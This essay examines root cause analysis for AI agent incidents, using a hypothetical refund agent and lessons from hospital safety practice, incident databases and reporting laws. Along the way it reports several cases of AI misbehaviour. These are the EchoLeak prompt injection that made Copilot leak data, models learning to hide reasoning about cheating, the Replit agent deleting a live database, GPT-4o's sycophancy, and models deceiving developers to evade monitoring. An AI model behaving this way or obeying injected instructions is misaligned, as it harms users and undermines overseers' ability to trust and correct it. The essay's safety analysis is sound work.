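The Foundation recommends starting an RCA within 72 hours and finishing it within 30 to 45 days. The team should have four to six members, including an expert on the process and someone unfamiliar with it. People involved in the event should be witnesses but not members, since they might steer the team away from their own part in it or propose excessive remedies out of guilt. In the refund case, this excludes the engineer who built the agent and the employee who uploaded the new policy. A small company where nobody else understands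 the agent could bring in an outside engineer.

### Timeline and interviews

The team begins with a timeline or flow diagram, marks the gaps in it, and looks for each point where events departed from what should have happened. It also visits the place where the event occurred and examines the equipment.

An agent's trace provides much of the timeline, but it may start too late. Vincent and colleagues warn that there is no simple rule for how far back to go. In their example, a baby is born in very poor condition after an emergency caesarean. Reviewers might concentrate on the last stages of labour, although the more important problem was a lack of close monitoring earlier in the pregnancy. The trace of the refund begins when the customer asks for her money, but the timeline should begin no later than 1 March, when the shop changed its policy. The timeline should also record what went well.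 The agent verified the customer's identity and kept within its spending limit, and an employee corrected the payment after the customer complained.

Some of the records may no longer exist. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) reports that Anthropic stored inputs and outputs for 30 days by default, and that some customers could arrange for it to store nothing. If the shop had relied on 30-day storage, by the time of the complaint in late April it would have lost its records of the first three weeks of refunds under the new policy.

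Interviews come next. In the London Protocol, the interviewer first establishes what happened, then asks which problems arose, what contributed to each, and how staff dealt with the consequences. The National Patient Safety Foundation's guiding question, taken from the safety researcher Sidney Dekker, is why people's actions made sense to them at the time.

A model cannot answer this question reliably. The reasoning it wrote during the run may also misrepresent how it reached its decision, and training can make that reasoning less informative. Baker and colleagues, cited by Ezell and colleagues, found that penalising models for reasoning about cheating on a task could teach them to hide their misbehaviour. The nearest substitute for an interview is to reconstruct what information the agent had at each step. At step 2, it had an instruction to pay what the policy allowed and two titles with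 dates, the older one listed first.

The team can still interview the people involved. Suppose the employee who uploaded the new policy says she was asked to publish it but not to remove the old one. The engineer says the search tool ranks documents by how closely their wording matches the query and ignores their dates. He tested it in February, when the shop had only one policy on opened goods. Their answers explain much that the trace could not, and both people acted reasonably.

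### Finding the contributing factors

The simplest tool for moving from events to causes is the "five whys", in which the team asks why the event happened, then asks why about each answer, until it reaches something it can change. For the refund, the questions might run as follows:

1. Why did the customer receive $16 too little? The agent deducted 20%.
2. Why did it deduct 20%? It followed the old policy.
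3. Why did it follow the old policy? The old policy was still in the document store.
4. Why was it still there? The employee who published the new policy did not remove it.
5. Why did she not remove it? The shop's publishing procedure has no step for removing old policies.

Each answer is correct, but other answers or questions would have led the team to different causes. If it had answered the third question by saying that the agent opened only one of two documents, it would have been led to the agent's instructions. If it had asked why the payment went through, it would have been led to the refund tool. A fishbone diagram records these routes in one place. The team writes the event at the head of a fish's skeleton and draws a bone for each category of cause, such as equipment, procedures or communication.

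Investigators can take the categories from an existing framework so that they don't settle for the most obvious ones. The London Protocol has eight: the patient, individual staff, the task, the team, the working environment, technology, the organisation, and its institutional context, which includes finance and regulation. Its developers expanded the original seven because digital tools and AI had changed clinical work.

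Aviation investigators use the Human Factors Analysis and Classification System (HFACS), which Ezell and colleagues cite as a precedent for their own scheme. HFACS has four levels. The lowest is unsafe acts, such as errors of skill. Above it are the preconditions for those acts, such as a difficult environment, then unsafe supervision, such as a manager planning an inappropriate operation, and then organisational influences. In the refund case, the unsafe act was applying an expired rule, and one precondition was a document store that held two conflicting policies. If nobody at the shop was checking a sample of the agent's refunds, that was a weakness in supervision. The incomplete publishing procedure was an organisational influence.

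HFACS prompts investigators to consider managers as well as the person at the controls, but it has no obvious place for a model's training data. Ezell and colleagues therefore propose three types of factor for AI agents. System factors are features of the agent that stay the same between uses, including its training and its scaffolding (the code that connects the model to its tools). Contextual factors are the conditions of a particular use. Cognitive errors are flaws in how the agent handled the task, and they result from the other two types. The table shows which records an investigator needs for each type.

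| Type of factor | What it covers | Main records needed |
|---|---|---|
| System factors | Training and feedback data, learning methods, the system prompt (the developer's standing instructions) and scaffolding | System prompt, scaffolding logs and code, system documentation, change logs |
| Contextual factors | How the task was defined, the tools, and the information available | User prompts, retrieved material, and each tool's version, instructions, access requirements, state and errors |
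| Cognitive errors | Observation, understanding, decision-making and the execution of actions | Reasoning traces, and records of the model's responses and actions |

Reasoning traces and records of actions can also provide evidence of system and contextual factors. To reconstruct an incident, investigators need access to the same model version and settings, including the random seed and the temperature, which controls how much the output varies.

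Ezell and colleagues' list seems too narrow because it does not match user prompts or retrieved material to cognitive errors. To show that an agent overlooked something, an investigator has to show that it was available to the agent. In the refund case, the list of search results is the evidence that the agent passed over the newer policy.

To illustrate the four kinds of cognitive error, Ezell and colleagues imagine a coding assistant that is adding payments to a website:

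- **Observation:** it overlooks code that already does part of the job.
- **Understanding:** it does not grasp that subscriptions require repeated billing.
- **Decision-making:** it builds its own form for card details when a safer ready-made one exists.
- **Action:** it leaves out the code for handling errors.

Ezell and colleagues define these errors by observable behaviour and do not assume that the agent has a human-like mind. But the same behaviour may fit several categories. The refund agent might not have registered the second title, which would be a failure of observation. It might have registered the title without recognising that a later policy replaces an earlier one, or recognised this and decided that one document was enough. The recorded actions would be the same in all three cases.

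#### EchoLeak

The same difficulty arises in Ezell and colleagues' main case study, EchoLeak. This was a vulnerability in Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant with access to users' email. Security researchers at Aim Labs found that an attacker could email a user hidden instructions that could make Copilot disclose confidential data without the user doing anything. Microsoft fixed the problem after the researchers reported it.

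Ezell and colleagues used public information to identify factors of all three types. Copilot's scaffolding did not filter out the malicious instructions or stop confidential information from leaking. The attacker could place text in an inbox that Copilot read. The model followed the instructions, either because it could not distinguish them from the user's requests or because it recognised them as malicious and complied anyway.

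Outsiders could not tell which of these two explanations was right, although the explanations suggest different repairs. Outsiders also could not determine how Microsoft had designed its defences or exactly what kinds of email would get past them. To answer these questions and judge whether Microsoft's repair was adequate, investigators would have needed the activity logs, the model's reasoning, and documentation of the defences before and after the change.

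Investigators with access to these records may still be unable to establish the cause. In April 2025, an update to GPT-4o made the model excessively flattering. OpenAI had complete access to its own system, but could say only that several changes that had each looked beneficial alone may have combined to cause the problem.

### Writing causal statements

Once the team has its contributing factors, it writes each one as a causal statement. In the format that the National Patient Safety Foundation recommends, a cause leads to an effect, which makes the event more likely. Five rules, adapted from work on aircraft maintenance, govern the wording:

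1. Show how the cause led to the effect.
2. Describe specifically what was wrong, and avoid words such as "poor" or "inadequate".
3. Give every human error a preceding cause.
4. Give every breach of procedure a preceding cause.
5. Treat a failure to act as a cause only if there was already a duty to act.

Under the third rule, "the resident selected the wrong dose" is unacceptable. An acceptable statement would be that the ordering screen displays the doses too close together, which makes a wrong selection more likely.

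The explanation "the model predicted this" breaks the same rule. A language model also produces its correct answers by predicting text, so prediction cannot explain why a particular answer was wrong. "The model hallucinated" is little better because it only names the error.

The Foundation justifies the rule by arguing, like Reason, that correcting one person leaves colleagues just as likely to repeat the error. This applies only partly to models, because retraining a model changes every copy that receives the update. But retraining can also change behaviour that was working well, and a shop that rents its model from another company usually cannot retrain it freely.

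For the refund, the team might write five statements:

1. The publishing procedure has no step for removing a policy that has lapsed, so both versions stayed in the document store, which made it more likely that the agent would apply the old one.
2. The search tool ignores dates when it ranks documents, so it listed the old policy first, which made it more likely that the agent would open that one.
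3. The agent's instructions do not tell it to compare documents on the same subject, which made it more likely that it would stop after reading one.
4. The refund tool checks only that a payment is no more than $100, which made it more likely that a wrong amount would reach the customer.
5. Nobody at the shop checks a sample of refunds, and the agent told customers that the reduced sum was the full amount due, so the fault was more likely to continue unnoticed.

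The third statement mentions the instructions because of the fifth rule. The agent had to pay what the policy allowed, but nobody had told it to open every document the search returned.

Documents and interviews can confirm that the publishing procedure lacks a step, that the refund tool checks only the limit, and that nobody samples refunds, but not that the order of the titles or the gap in the instructions affected the agent's choice. The team should mark these last two statements as hypotheses, which the shop could test by re-running the failure with only the title order or only the instructions changed.

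None of the five is the root cause. Removing the old policy would have prevented this underpayment, but so would a refund tool that calculated the correct amount itself. The team can reasonably decide which weakness to repair first by weighing the cost and benefit of each repair.

### Recommendations and follow-up

The team then proposes actions, preferably ones that do not depend on people remembering to be careful. The National Patient Safety Foundation recommends that each action have a deadline, a measure of success and one named person in charge, because a committee dilutes responsibility. A senior manager approves each action or records the reason for refusing it. In the MRI example, the hospital decides to install metal detectors at the doors of its magnet rooms. A named doctor will test each detector with five metal objects, including an oxygen cylinder, all of which must set off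 the alarm. Afterwards, the hospital tells the staff and patients involved what it found.

Vincent and colleagues advise choosing the few recommendations likely to help most, and warn against major organisational changes because of a single incident. For the shop, removing the old policy and adding a step to the publishing procedure would be cheap and uncontroversial. Rebuilding the refund tool would cost more, so the shop might first check whether the agent makes similar errors with other policies. It should also repay the other 13 customers.

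Checking whether a repair worked is harder with an agent, because its behaviour is partly random. With the fault in place, the agent still paid the right amount in 36 of 50 cases, or 72%. Suppose the shop makes a repair that has no effect, then tests the agent on five refunds. If each refund has an independent 72% chance of being correct, the chance that all five are correct is 0.72^5, or about 19%, so the shop could easily conclude that the repair had worked. With 15 test refunds, the chance that all are correct despite the useless repair falls below 1%.

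### Language models as analysts

An RCA takes a lot of skilled time, so researchers have tested whether language models can do part of the work. *Augmenting patient safety surveillance in radiation oncology* (Wang, De Ornelas and colleagues, 2026) tested four models on 19 published cases from a US reporting system for radiotherapy. The models were given the description of each event but not the experts' analysis. They were asked to produce a sequence of events with three "whys", a cause-and-effect diagram, causal statements, lessons and suggested actions. Five medical physicists rated the results, two per case, without knowing which model had produced which analysis.

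| Measure | Gemini 2.5 Pro | GPT-4o | Grok 3 | o3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of the experts' causes that the model found (recall) | 0.80 | 0.75 | 0.72 | 0.69 |
| Share of the model's causes that matched the experts' report (precision) | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.61 | 0.66 |
| Share of the model's causes that the physicists judged correct | 0.92 | 0.88 | 0.82 | 0.77 |
| Cases with fabricated or inaccurate information | 11% | 32% | 29% | 61% |
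| Overall rating out of 5 | 4.82 | 4.26 | 4.26 | 3.76 |

The differences were statistically significant in the other three measures, but not in recall or precision. All four models scored higher when the physicists judged their causes directly than when the researchers compared them with the published report. Some of the causes that counted against the models' precision were therefore plausible ones that the experts had left out. According to Wang and colleagues, the fabrications were mostly minor and were typically explanatory details that the description did not support. But the researchers did not grade their severity, and an invented detail in an RCA could lead a team to investigate the wrong cause.

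The physicists often disagreed about quality. On the five-point scales, two raters gave identical scores only 43% to 51% of the time, though they were within one point of each other in at least 76% of cases. No human analysts worked from the same short descriptions, so the scores cannot show whether the models did better or worse than people would have. Developers have since released much stronger models than these four.

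A more basic limitation is that the models received a finished account of each event, which may have contained clues to its causes. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that the task may have tested structured summarising more than independent reasoning. The public cases might also have appeared in the models' training data. The researchers also tried Gemini on two private cases and found the results promising, but had no expert analysis for comparison.

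Much of the work in a real RCA is gathering evidence. A model could do more of this work for the refund than for a radiotherapy error, because the trace, documents and payment records are all digital. It could have found the other 13 underpayments, but it would have needed the employee's account to learn why the old policy was still there.

One of the 19 cases involved no harm or breakdown in the work, only a routine alert during treatment. Three of the models wrote an RCA anyway, with explanations that the description did not support. The fourth did not write one and failed every measure for that case, although the physicists concluded that it had interpreted the event correctly.

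## What can incident reporting contribute?

An investigation can begin only after somebody notices a problem. In the refund case, a complaint revealed only one of the 14 underpayments, and the shop had to search its records to find the others. Hospitals have spent decades trying to get staff to report more incidents, and their results suggest how far AI developers can rely on reports.

### How hospital reporting works

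In most hospitals any staff member can file a report, usually on an electronic form with a free-text description and a few fixed categories. Nurses file far more than doctors do. Milch and colleagues (2006) analysed 92,547 reports from 26 American hospitals and found that registered nurses wrote nearly half of them and doctors fewer than 2%. Reports therefore tend to cover what nurses see, such as falls and medication errors, better than diagnostic errors.

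The reporter or a reviewer then rates the severity. A widely used American scale for medication errors runs from A (circumstances that could lead to an error) to I (an error that may have contributed to a death). If a pharmacist catches a wrong dose before it reaches the patient, the error is category B. If the patient takes it but is not harmed, it is C or D. Both cases are near misses. The scale measures what happened to the patient, so the same error can be rated B in one case and I in another.

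Near misses are useful because they are more common than harmful events and often have the same causes. Staff may also find them easier to discuss, since nobody was hurt. But a nurse who reports her own mistake still takes a risk, so many systems promise confidentiality. Unlike in an anonymous system, the people who run a confidential one know who reported and can ask questions before they remove the name. In the United States, a 2005 federal law lets hospitals send reports to specialist patient safety organisations and keeps most of that material out of lawsuits, though the patient's medical record remains available to the court.

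The people who receive a report should tell staff what they learned from it and what they changed. A nurse who never hears back has little reason to spend ten minutes on the next form.

### Under-reporting and the missing denominator

In 2012 the Inspector General of the US Department of Health and Human Services published a test of hospital incident reporting systems. Reviewers had searched the medical records of a sample of Medicare patients for harm caused by care, and the Inspector General's office then asked the hospitals whether their reporting systems contained those events. The systems had captured about 14% of them. Staff often had not thought of the missed events as something to report. A 2025 report by the same office, on patients discharged in 2018, found that hospitals had failed to capture about half of the harm and had investigated few of the events they did capture. The two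 studies used different samples, so they don't establish a trend.

Under-reporting would matter less if it were constant, but it varies between wards and over time. The number of reports depends on three quantities:

reports = number of cases × failure rate × share of failures reported

Suppose a large retailer uses an agent for refunds and makes it easier for customers to complain at the end of April.

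| | April | May |
|---|---|---|
| Refunds handled | 10,000 | 20,000 |
| Failure rate | 2% | 1% |
| Failures | 200 | 200 |
| Share of failures reported | 5% | 10% |
| Reports | 10 | 20 |

Reports doubled while the failure rate halved, so a manager who saw only the bottom row would conclude that the agent had got worse. Dividing reports by refunds would still hide the improvement, because it gives 0.1% for both months. The manager also needs to know what share of failures customers report, which cannot be worked out from the reports.

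The retailer could instead check a random sample of refunds, much as the Inspector General's reviewers checked medical records. A sample of 1,000 refunds from each month should contain about 20 failures in April and 10 in May. With so few failures, chance could affect the comparison, but the samples would still estimate the failure rate.

### Public databases of AI failures

Anyone can search the AI Incident Database or submit a case to it, and most of its evidence comes from the press. Its editors host several classification schemes because they think reasonable people may classify the same event differently. Sidhu and colleagues found that nobody had applied any of the schemes to the whole database.

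The Goals, Methods and Failures taxonomy covers the technical causes of AI incidents. In *A Taxonomic System for Failure Cause Analysis of Open Source AI Incidents*, Pittaras and McGregor apply it to a case in which Israeli police arrested a Palestinian man after Facebook translated his Arabic "good morning" as "attack them" in Hebrew. Annotators recorded the system's goal as translation and its method as neural networks, which news coverage had mentioned. They inferred two causes, limited training data and biased data, from similar incidents in the database and expert knowledge of translation systems. They mark each label "known" if they are nearly certain of it and "potential" if they are less sure but still think it likely.

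In the first 41 incidents, annotators marked 48.7% of the labels as known, meaning they were nearly certain of them. This figure overstates how much was known about causes, because it includes goals, which news stories nearly always make clear. The published averages imply about 304 labels, of which 148 were known and 49 were goals. If every goal was known, only 99 of the other 255 labels were, or 39%. Annotators also consult the labels on earlier incidents of the same type, so a plausible early guess can spread to later cases and look like a pattern.

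The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) runs a monitor that groups news stories into incidents, where harm occurred, and hazards, where it could have. It adds the type of harm, its severity, who was affected and where. The OECD has also published a common reporting framework with 29 criteria. According to Sidhu and colleagues, the criteria include whether the AI system was a direct cause or a contributing factor, whether people misused it or relied on it too much, how autonomous it was, and whether several systems interacted. News articles seldom contain this information, so the framework would be more useful to someone with access to the system.

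#### The Agent Incident Registry

The most detailed public source on agent incidents is *The Agent Incident Registry*, in which Kumar, HN and colleagues (2026) catalogue 487 records of events disclosed between 2022 and early September 2026. They searched 17 kinds of source, including security advisories, court records and the press, and merged 115 duplicates. Each record has a supporting quotation and labels for what triggered the event, what part the agent played, and whether anyone suffered a real consequence. If the source doesn't cover a point, they mark it as unknown.

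The registry separates realised harm from demonstrations of possible harm. In July 2025, a coding agent on the Replit platform deleted a company's live database, which the registry classes as realised harm. EchoLeak, a weakness in Microsoft's Copilot, counts as a demonstration because no source documented harm to a customer. How an event became public largely predicts which group it falls into.

| How the event became public | Records | With realised harm |
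|---|---|---|
| Attack or attempted attack in real use | 110 | 92 |
| Failure with no attacker involved | 92 | 87 |
| Weakness that a researcher or company disclosed | 199 | 2 |
| Research demonstration | 86 | 3 |

Of all the records, 38% involved realised harm, but this figure mostly reflects how many security researchers published their findings. Kumar and colleagues warn against reading it as the risk of using agents. In the narrower set of 336 records in which a generative AI system acted, 24% involved realised harm. To test how much a few prolific sources affected this share, they removed the ten largest, and it rose to 40%.

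Such data can mislead when incidents involving different kinds of system come to light in different ways. In the same 336 records, 8% of those about simple assistants involved realised harm, against 54% of those about fully autonomous agents. But most of the records about assistants came from researchers who had disclosed a weakness before anyone exploited it. When Kumar and colleagues recalculated the shares for the whole catalogue, giving each level of autonomy the same mix of disclosure routes, the figures were 42% for assistants and 45% for fully autonomous agents. The adjusted figures are rough too, because some groups contained only one or two records. Autonomy may well increase risk, but this catalogue can't show by how much.

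The registry also contains few near misses. Of the 92 failures with no attacker, only five caused no actual harm. Harmless errors are more common than harmful ones in hospitals, and probably among agents too, but an agent that nearly deletes a database seldom makes the news. The registry has little information on defences that worked, either. For 390 of the 487 records, the sources did not show whether a safeguard held.

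The registry is better suited to finding gaps in tests. Kumar and colleagues compared it with InjecAgent, a set of 1,054 test cases in which an attacker hides instructions in material that an agent reads. Every case involves an attacker, so a developer who relied on InjecAgent alone would never test for failures like the Replit deletion or the wrong refund. One well-documented event is enough to show that a kind of failure can happen, so finding this gap doesn't require a failure rate. However, the second reviewer could see the first person's labels while checking them, so the project has no measure of independent agreement. The researchers also acknowledge a conflict of interest because their employer sells security products for agents.

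### Developers' own logs

A developer's logs can supply much of what public databases lack. They cover successful runs as well as failures, so they can be used to calculate failure rates, and they record near misses that journalists never hear about. Outsiders rarely see these logs, except for extracts that companies choose to publish in accounts of their own failures.

Developers use automated monitors to search these logs. Fast filters screen inputs and outputs during use, slower ones re-examine suspicious exchanges, and other monitors periodically review records in bulk. People still find many of the problems. Sidhu and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Yan and colleagues in which people reported 38.3% of incidents in generative-AI cloud services and automated monitors found the rest. The percentage doesn't apply directly to agents, because it covers only incidents that came to light and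 because problems with a cloud service differ from an agent's bad decisions. But it is good evidence that monitoring alone would miss many problems.

In the refund case, the agent verified the customer, stayed below its $100 limit and sent a polite message, so a monitor looking for errors or forbidden actions would have had nothing to flag. But the customer knew she was $16 short. Some harms are even harder to find in a log, such as harm from bad advice that a user follows a week later. The developer depends on somebody outside the company to report these.

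### Reporting laws in December 2026

Several laws now require AI companies to report certain events to a government. The table gives the main duties.

| Rule | What a company must report | Deadline | Applies from |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 73 | Serious incidents involving high-risk AI systems | 15 days; 10 for a death; 2 for serious, irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure or a widespread infringement | 2 August 2026 on paper, but the high-risk rules it depends on start in December 2027 |
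| EU AI Act, Article 55, with the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice | Serious incidents involving the most powerful general-purpose models | Under the Code: 2 to 15 days for a first report, including 5 for a serious security breach | 2 August 2025 |
| California's SB 53 | "Critical safety incidents" involving frontier models | 15 days; 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | 1 January 2026 |
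| New York's RAISE Act | The same category as in California | 72 hours | 1 January 2027 |

#### The EU AI Act

Article 73 of the EU AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems, such as those used in recruitment or critical infrastructure, to report serious incidents. These are incidents that lead, directly or indirectly, to death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of fundamental-rights law, or serious harm to property or the environment. The duty therefore doesn't cover near misses, and it wouldn't cover an error such as a wrong refund.

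The deadlines run from the day the provider, or in some cases the organisation using the system, becomes aware of the incident. The provider may send an incomplete report first and must then investigate, assess the risk and take corrective action. It must also tell the authorities before altering the system in a way that could affect a later search for causes, according to the amended text set out in *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) by the law firm Osborne Clarke. An AI company might otherwise replace the model within hours and destroy the best evidence of what went wrong. Hospitals have a similar reason to set aside a faulty infusion pump before anyone resets it.

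It is not entirely clear when Article 73 starts to apply. The Future of Life Institute's *Article 73* gives 2 August 2026, the date in the original Act. In July 2026, however, the EU postponed the rules that define high-risk systems and set out their providers' main obligations. The Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for uses such as recruitment and 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. The postponement does not mention Article 73, but the amended Act generally covers high-risk systems on the market before those dates only if their design changes significantly afterwards. The most natural reading is that Article 73 is formally in force but has almost no systems to apply to yet.

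The guidance was also late. The Act required it by August 2025, but the Commission didn't open a consultation on a draft until that September. The first aim of reporting in the European Commission's *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act* (2025) is an early warning system that lets authorities spot harmful patterns. A duty to report only serious, realised harm will give fewer early warnings than one that includes near misses.

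Most reports will go to national authorities. But the Commission's AI Office will receive reports from companies under its exclusive supervision, according to a summary by the law firm Orrick, *EU AI Act Update* (2026). These companies include many that build a system on their own general-purpose model. For AI in medical devices, Article 73 requires reports only of breaches of fundamental rights, because existing device law already requires manufacturers to report injuries.

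#### The Code of Practice

Providers of general-purpose models that pose what the Act calls systemic risk have a separate duty to track serious incidents and report them to the AI Office without undue delay. The Code of Practice, published in its final form in July 2025, describes how to do this. Signing the Code is voluntary, but the duty applies to providers whether or not they sign.

The Code comes closer to clinical practice than the other rules. A company's report under the Code should include the chain of events and a root cause analysis that describes the outputs that led to the incident and the factors behind them, including the inputs and any safeguards that failed. It should also include related patterns from the company's monitoring, such as data on near misses. A near miss alone does not trigger a report, but a company that has had a serious incident should look for the near misses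 that preceded it. The final report is due within 60 days of the incident's resolution. These requirements don't prevent a company from stopping at one cause, as the hospital did after the heparin overdose.

#### California and New York

SB 53 requires developers of the largest models to report critical safety incidents to California's Office of Emergency Services. Three of the four kinds of incident it defines require harm: theft of or tampering with a model's weights (the numbers that determine its behaviour) that results in death or injury, loss of control of a model that results in death or injury, and harm from a catastrophic risk. The fourth doesn't require harm, so it covers one narrow kind of near miss, in which a model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring. The deception must materially increase catastrophic risk and occur outside a test designed to provoke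 it.

As worded, SB 53 would not require a developer to report the theft of a model's weights as a critical safety incident if nobody was injured. The EU Code would require the developer to report it within five days.

New York's legislature first defined safety incidents by reference to disasters that killed or seriously injured at least 100 people or did a billion dollars of damage. Sidhu and colleagues report that the final version of the state's RAISE Act adopted California's definition instead. New York's reporting deadline is much shorter than California's, so a company that operates in both states will probably follow New York's.

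### Should developers share near misses in confidence?

None of these laws creates a general system for reporting near misses. Aviation has had one since 1976. American pilots, controllers and mechanics report to NASA, which does not regulate them. Its analysts may call the reporter for details. They then remove identifying information and publish what others can use. A pilot who reports an unintentional violation within ten days can usually avoid a penalty from the regulator. Kumar and colleagues note that NASA itself states that the reports cannot measure how often events occur.

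The argument for copying this is stronger for AI in one respect, because thousands of companies may build on the same model, and a weakness that one of them discovers probably exists at the others. If the shop had caught the wrong refund before paying it, it could have reported that its agent received two policies, with the older one listed first, and opened only that one. Any company using the same model or search tool could then have checked its own documents. Public databases would not have included the case, because the refund was never paid.

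Companies already share some information of this kind. In 2025 the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, announced that its members had agreed to exchange information on vulnerabilities, threats and worrying capabilities. But its members are large developers, and many near misses occur at the businesses that use their models.

Liability is probably the greatest obstacle to reporting. A report that an agent nearly caused harm is evidence that the company knew of the danger, and a customer harmed later could use it in a lawsuit. American law partly addresses this problem in medicine by protecting the report but not the original records. A similar law for AI could protect the analysis that a company submits while leaving its traces and payment records open to courts and regulators. Legislators would have to create that protection and prevent companies from using it to hide harm that they must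 disclose.

Privacy is a problem because traces contain what customers typed, along with names, orders and sometimes medical details. Removing names may not be enough. Sidhu and colleagues cite research in which attackers recovered sensitive information from supposedly anonymised data. Heavy editing can also remove the detail that explains the failure. Unlike hospitals, developers can reproduce the failure with an invented customer and share that run instead. This would work for the refund, but less well for a failure that depended on the details of a long private conversation.

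Companies may also fear that rivals will learn their weaknesses or quote their report counts in sales pitches. The fear about counts is reasonable, since the company that reports most diligently would look the worst, but a neutral body could address it by never publishing counts by company. Competition law limits what rivals may tell each other, although the limits mainly concern prices and commercial plans. Details of an unrepaired security hole need stricter controls because an attacker could use them.

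An agent that handles a million tasks a month might produce thousands of near misses, and Sidhu and colleagues point out that nobody has settled whether a recurring failure counts as one incident or many. Asking for a report on every occurrence would overwhelm the people who read them, so it would make more sense to ask for one report per newly discovered way of failing, stating how many runs the company searched and how many times it found the failure. At least for failures that a search of the logs can detect, those two figures would give a failure rate, which hospital reports can't provide because they lack a denominator.

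## How far does knowing the outcome distort the search for causes?

Anyone who investigates an incident report or a customer's complaint knows from the start that something went wrong, which can change how they judge earlier decisions. Zwaan and Singh (2015), in *The challenges in defining and measuring diagnostic error*, discuss a 48-year-old woman who went to an emergency department with abdominal pain. The doctor considered a blocked bowel, but discussed with her the option of trying a constipation medicine first and returning if it did not work. This would spare her the radiation and cost of a CT scan. The medicine did not work, and a scan the next day showed that a hernia was blocking her bowel and she needed an operation.

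If she had only been constipated, most reviewers would have called the decision good practice. A panel of experts thought whether it was an error depended on how likely an obstruction had looked on the first day and how urgently it would have needed treatment. Those criteria are sensible, but a reviewer who already knows about the hernia would struggle to judge how likely an obstruction had looked.

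### Hindsight bias and outcome bias

Hindsight bias distorts people's estimates of how likely an event was, while outcome bias leads them to judge the quality of a decision by how it turned out. A reviewer can have one bias without the other, for example by accepting that a complication was a one-in-a-thousand event but still giving the surgeon a lower mark because it occurred.

*Hindsight ≠ foresight* (Fischhoff, 2003), a reprint of a 1975 paper, reports the classic experiments on hindsight bias. Fischhoff gave students short accounts of unfamiliar events, such as a conflict between the British and the Gurkhas in 1814, each with four possible outcomes. Four groups were each told that a different outcome had occurred, and a fifth was told nothing. Students rated an outcome as more likely if they had been told it happened, although at least three of the four reports had to be false. The reported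 outcome also changed which details in the account they thought mattered. In later experiments, Fischhoff asked people to answer as they would have without knowing the outcome, or to estimate what people who hadn't been told it would say. In both cases they overestimated how much they or others would have foreseen.

Attempts to replicate the original experiments have had mixed results. FORRT's *Hindsight is not equal to foresight*, an entry in a catalogue of replications, lists a successful replication from 2021 with 890 participants and two failures, one of them from 2025. But Salmen, Ermark and Fiedler (2022), in *Pragmatic, constructive, and reconstructive memory influences on the hindsight bias*, reproduced hindsight bias in two designs, and doctors have shown the same bias when judging medical cases.

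For *A Qualitative Study Exploring the Role of Hindsight Bias*, Hadjioannou, Lewis and colleagues (2022) had groups of doctors discuss a psychiatric patient's risk. Halfway through, the doctors learned that the patient had killed someone, had died by suicide or had come to no harm. The outcome did not change which treatment plan they preferred. But those who heard about a killing began to point to passages about danger to others that they had paid less attention to before, and participants constructed stories that explained the outcome. These are preliminary results from ten people, though they fit Fischhoff's finding about which details seem relevant. The same could happen in a root cause analysis, where the team's timeline may end up containing mainly the facts that lead to the known outcome.

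Experiments on outcome bias need a different design. *Toward quantifying trust dynamics* (2021) explains that experimenters keep the probability of each outcome constant, and sometimes tell participants what it is, so that only the outcome itself can account for a change in the rating. This matters because an outcome can be evidence about a decision when nobody knows the odds. For example, if a bridge collapses in its first week, an engineer has good reason to doubt its design.

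### Judging identical care

In 1991 Robert Caplan and colleagues asked 112 anaesthetists to judge cases in which a patient had been injured. Each case had two versions that described the same care, but the injury was temporary in one and permanent in the other. The anaesthetists rated the care as appropriate about 30 percentage points less often when the injury was permanent.

Plaum, Visser and colleagues (2024), in *Using case vignettes to study the presence of outcome, hindsight*, measured outcome bias and hindsight bias in the same doctors. They gave 191 Dutch emergency physicians and general practitioners four cases in which the care ranged from excellent to poor. They told each doctor, at random, that a patient had done well, that the patient had done badly, or nothing about the outcome. The doctors then rated the care and estimated how likely a bad outcome had been.

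| Case and intended quality of care | Rated adequate after a bad / unknown / good outcome | Estimated chance of a bad outcome after a bad / unknown / good outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Abdominal pain, good | 44% / 84% / 88% | 32% / 15% / 20% |
| Trauma, below average | 9% / 31% / 43% | 44% / 32% / 32% |
| Chest pain, poor | 5% / 8% / 24% | 62% / 49% / 38% |

Comparison with the group that wasn't told the outcome shows which way knowing it shifted opinion. In the abdominal case, a bad outcome made good care look inadequate. In the chest pain case, most doctors already disapproved of the care, and a good outcome had the larger effect, making poor care look better. The fourth case, a headache with excellent care, showed neither bias. Plaum and colleagues suggest that outcome bias may be weaker when care is excellent, but one case is weak evidence for this.

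A doctor who is unsure how often such patients deteriorate can reasonably learn something from a patient who did. But two-thirds of the participants had at least ten years of experience, so one patient's outcome should hardly have doubled their estimate for the abdominal case.

In *Does Knowledge of Clinical Case Outcome Influence Supervisor Evaluation* (2025), van Sassen, Mamede and colleagues at Erasmus Medical Center in Rotterdam asked 62 supervisors to grade trainees' reasoning in six invented cases. In one, a trainee treated a breathless patient for pneumonia without considering a blood clot in the lung. Half the supervisors read that the patient recovered, and the other half read that the patient got worse because of an undiagnosed clot. Across the six cases, the average score out of 10 was 6.26 after a good outcome and 5.25 after a bad one. The Dutch pass mark is 6, so the same reasoning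 passed on average when the outcome was good and failed when it was bad.

The lower score may have been at least as accurate as the higher one. In both versions the trainee had failed to consider the other diagnosis, and supervisors may have been too lenient when the patient recovered. The experiment had no group that wasn't told the outcome, so it can't show whether supervisors were too lenient in one version or too harsh in the other. Writing feedback did not change the scores. About 97% of the comments concerned the trainee's process, not the result, so someone reading the feedback would have seen little sign that the outcome had influenced it.

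#### Naming cognitive biases

*Is bias in the eye of the beholder?* (Zwaan, Monteiro and colleagues, 2017) tested the kind of coding that a cognitive-error taxonomy requires. Thirty-seven physicians each read eight cases and chose from a list the biases they thought the doctor had shown. The outcome implied a correct diagnosis in half the cases and a wrong one in the other half. Although the diagnostic process was the same, the physicians named an average of 1.75 biases when the diagnosis appeared correct and 3.45 when it appeared wrong. They reported individual biases 73% to 125% more often when the diagnosis appeared wrong.

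The reviewers also disagreed about which biases were present. Kappa for individual biases ranged from 0.000 to 0.044, so agreement was close to chance. The difficulty is inferring a state of mind from a written case. Reviewers can agree on simpler matters, such as the type of incident, for which an Australian review of investigations reached a kappa of 0.95.

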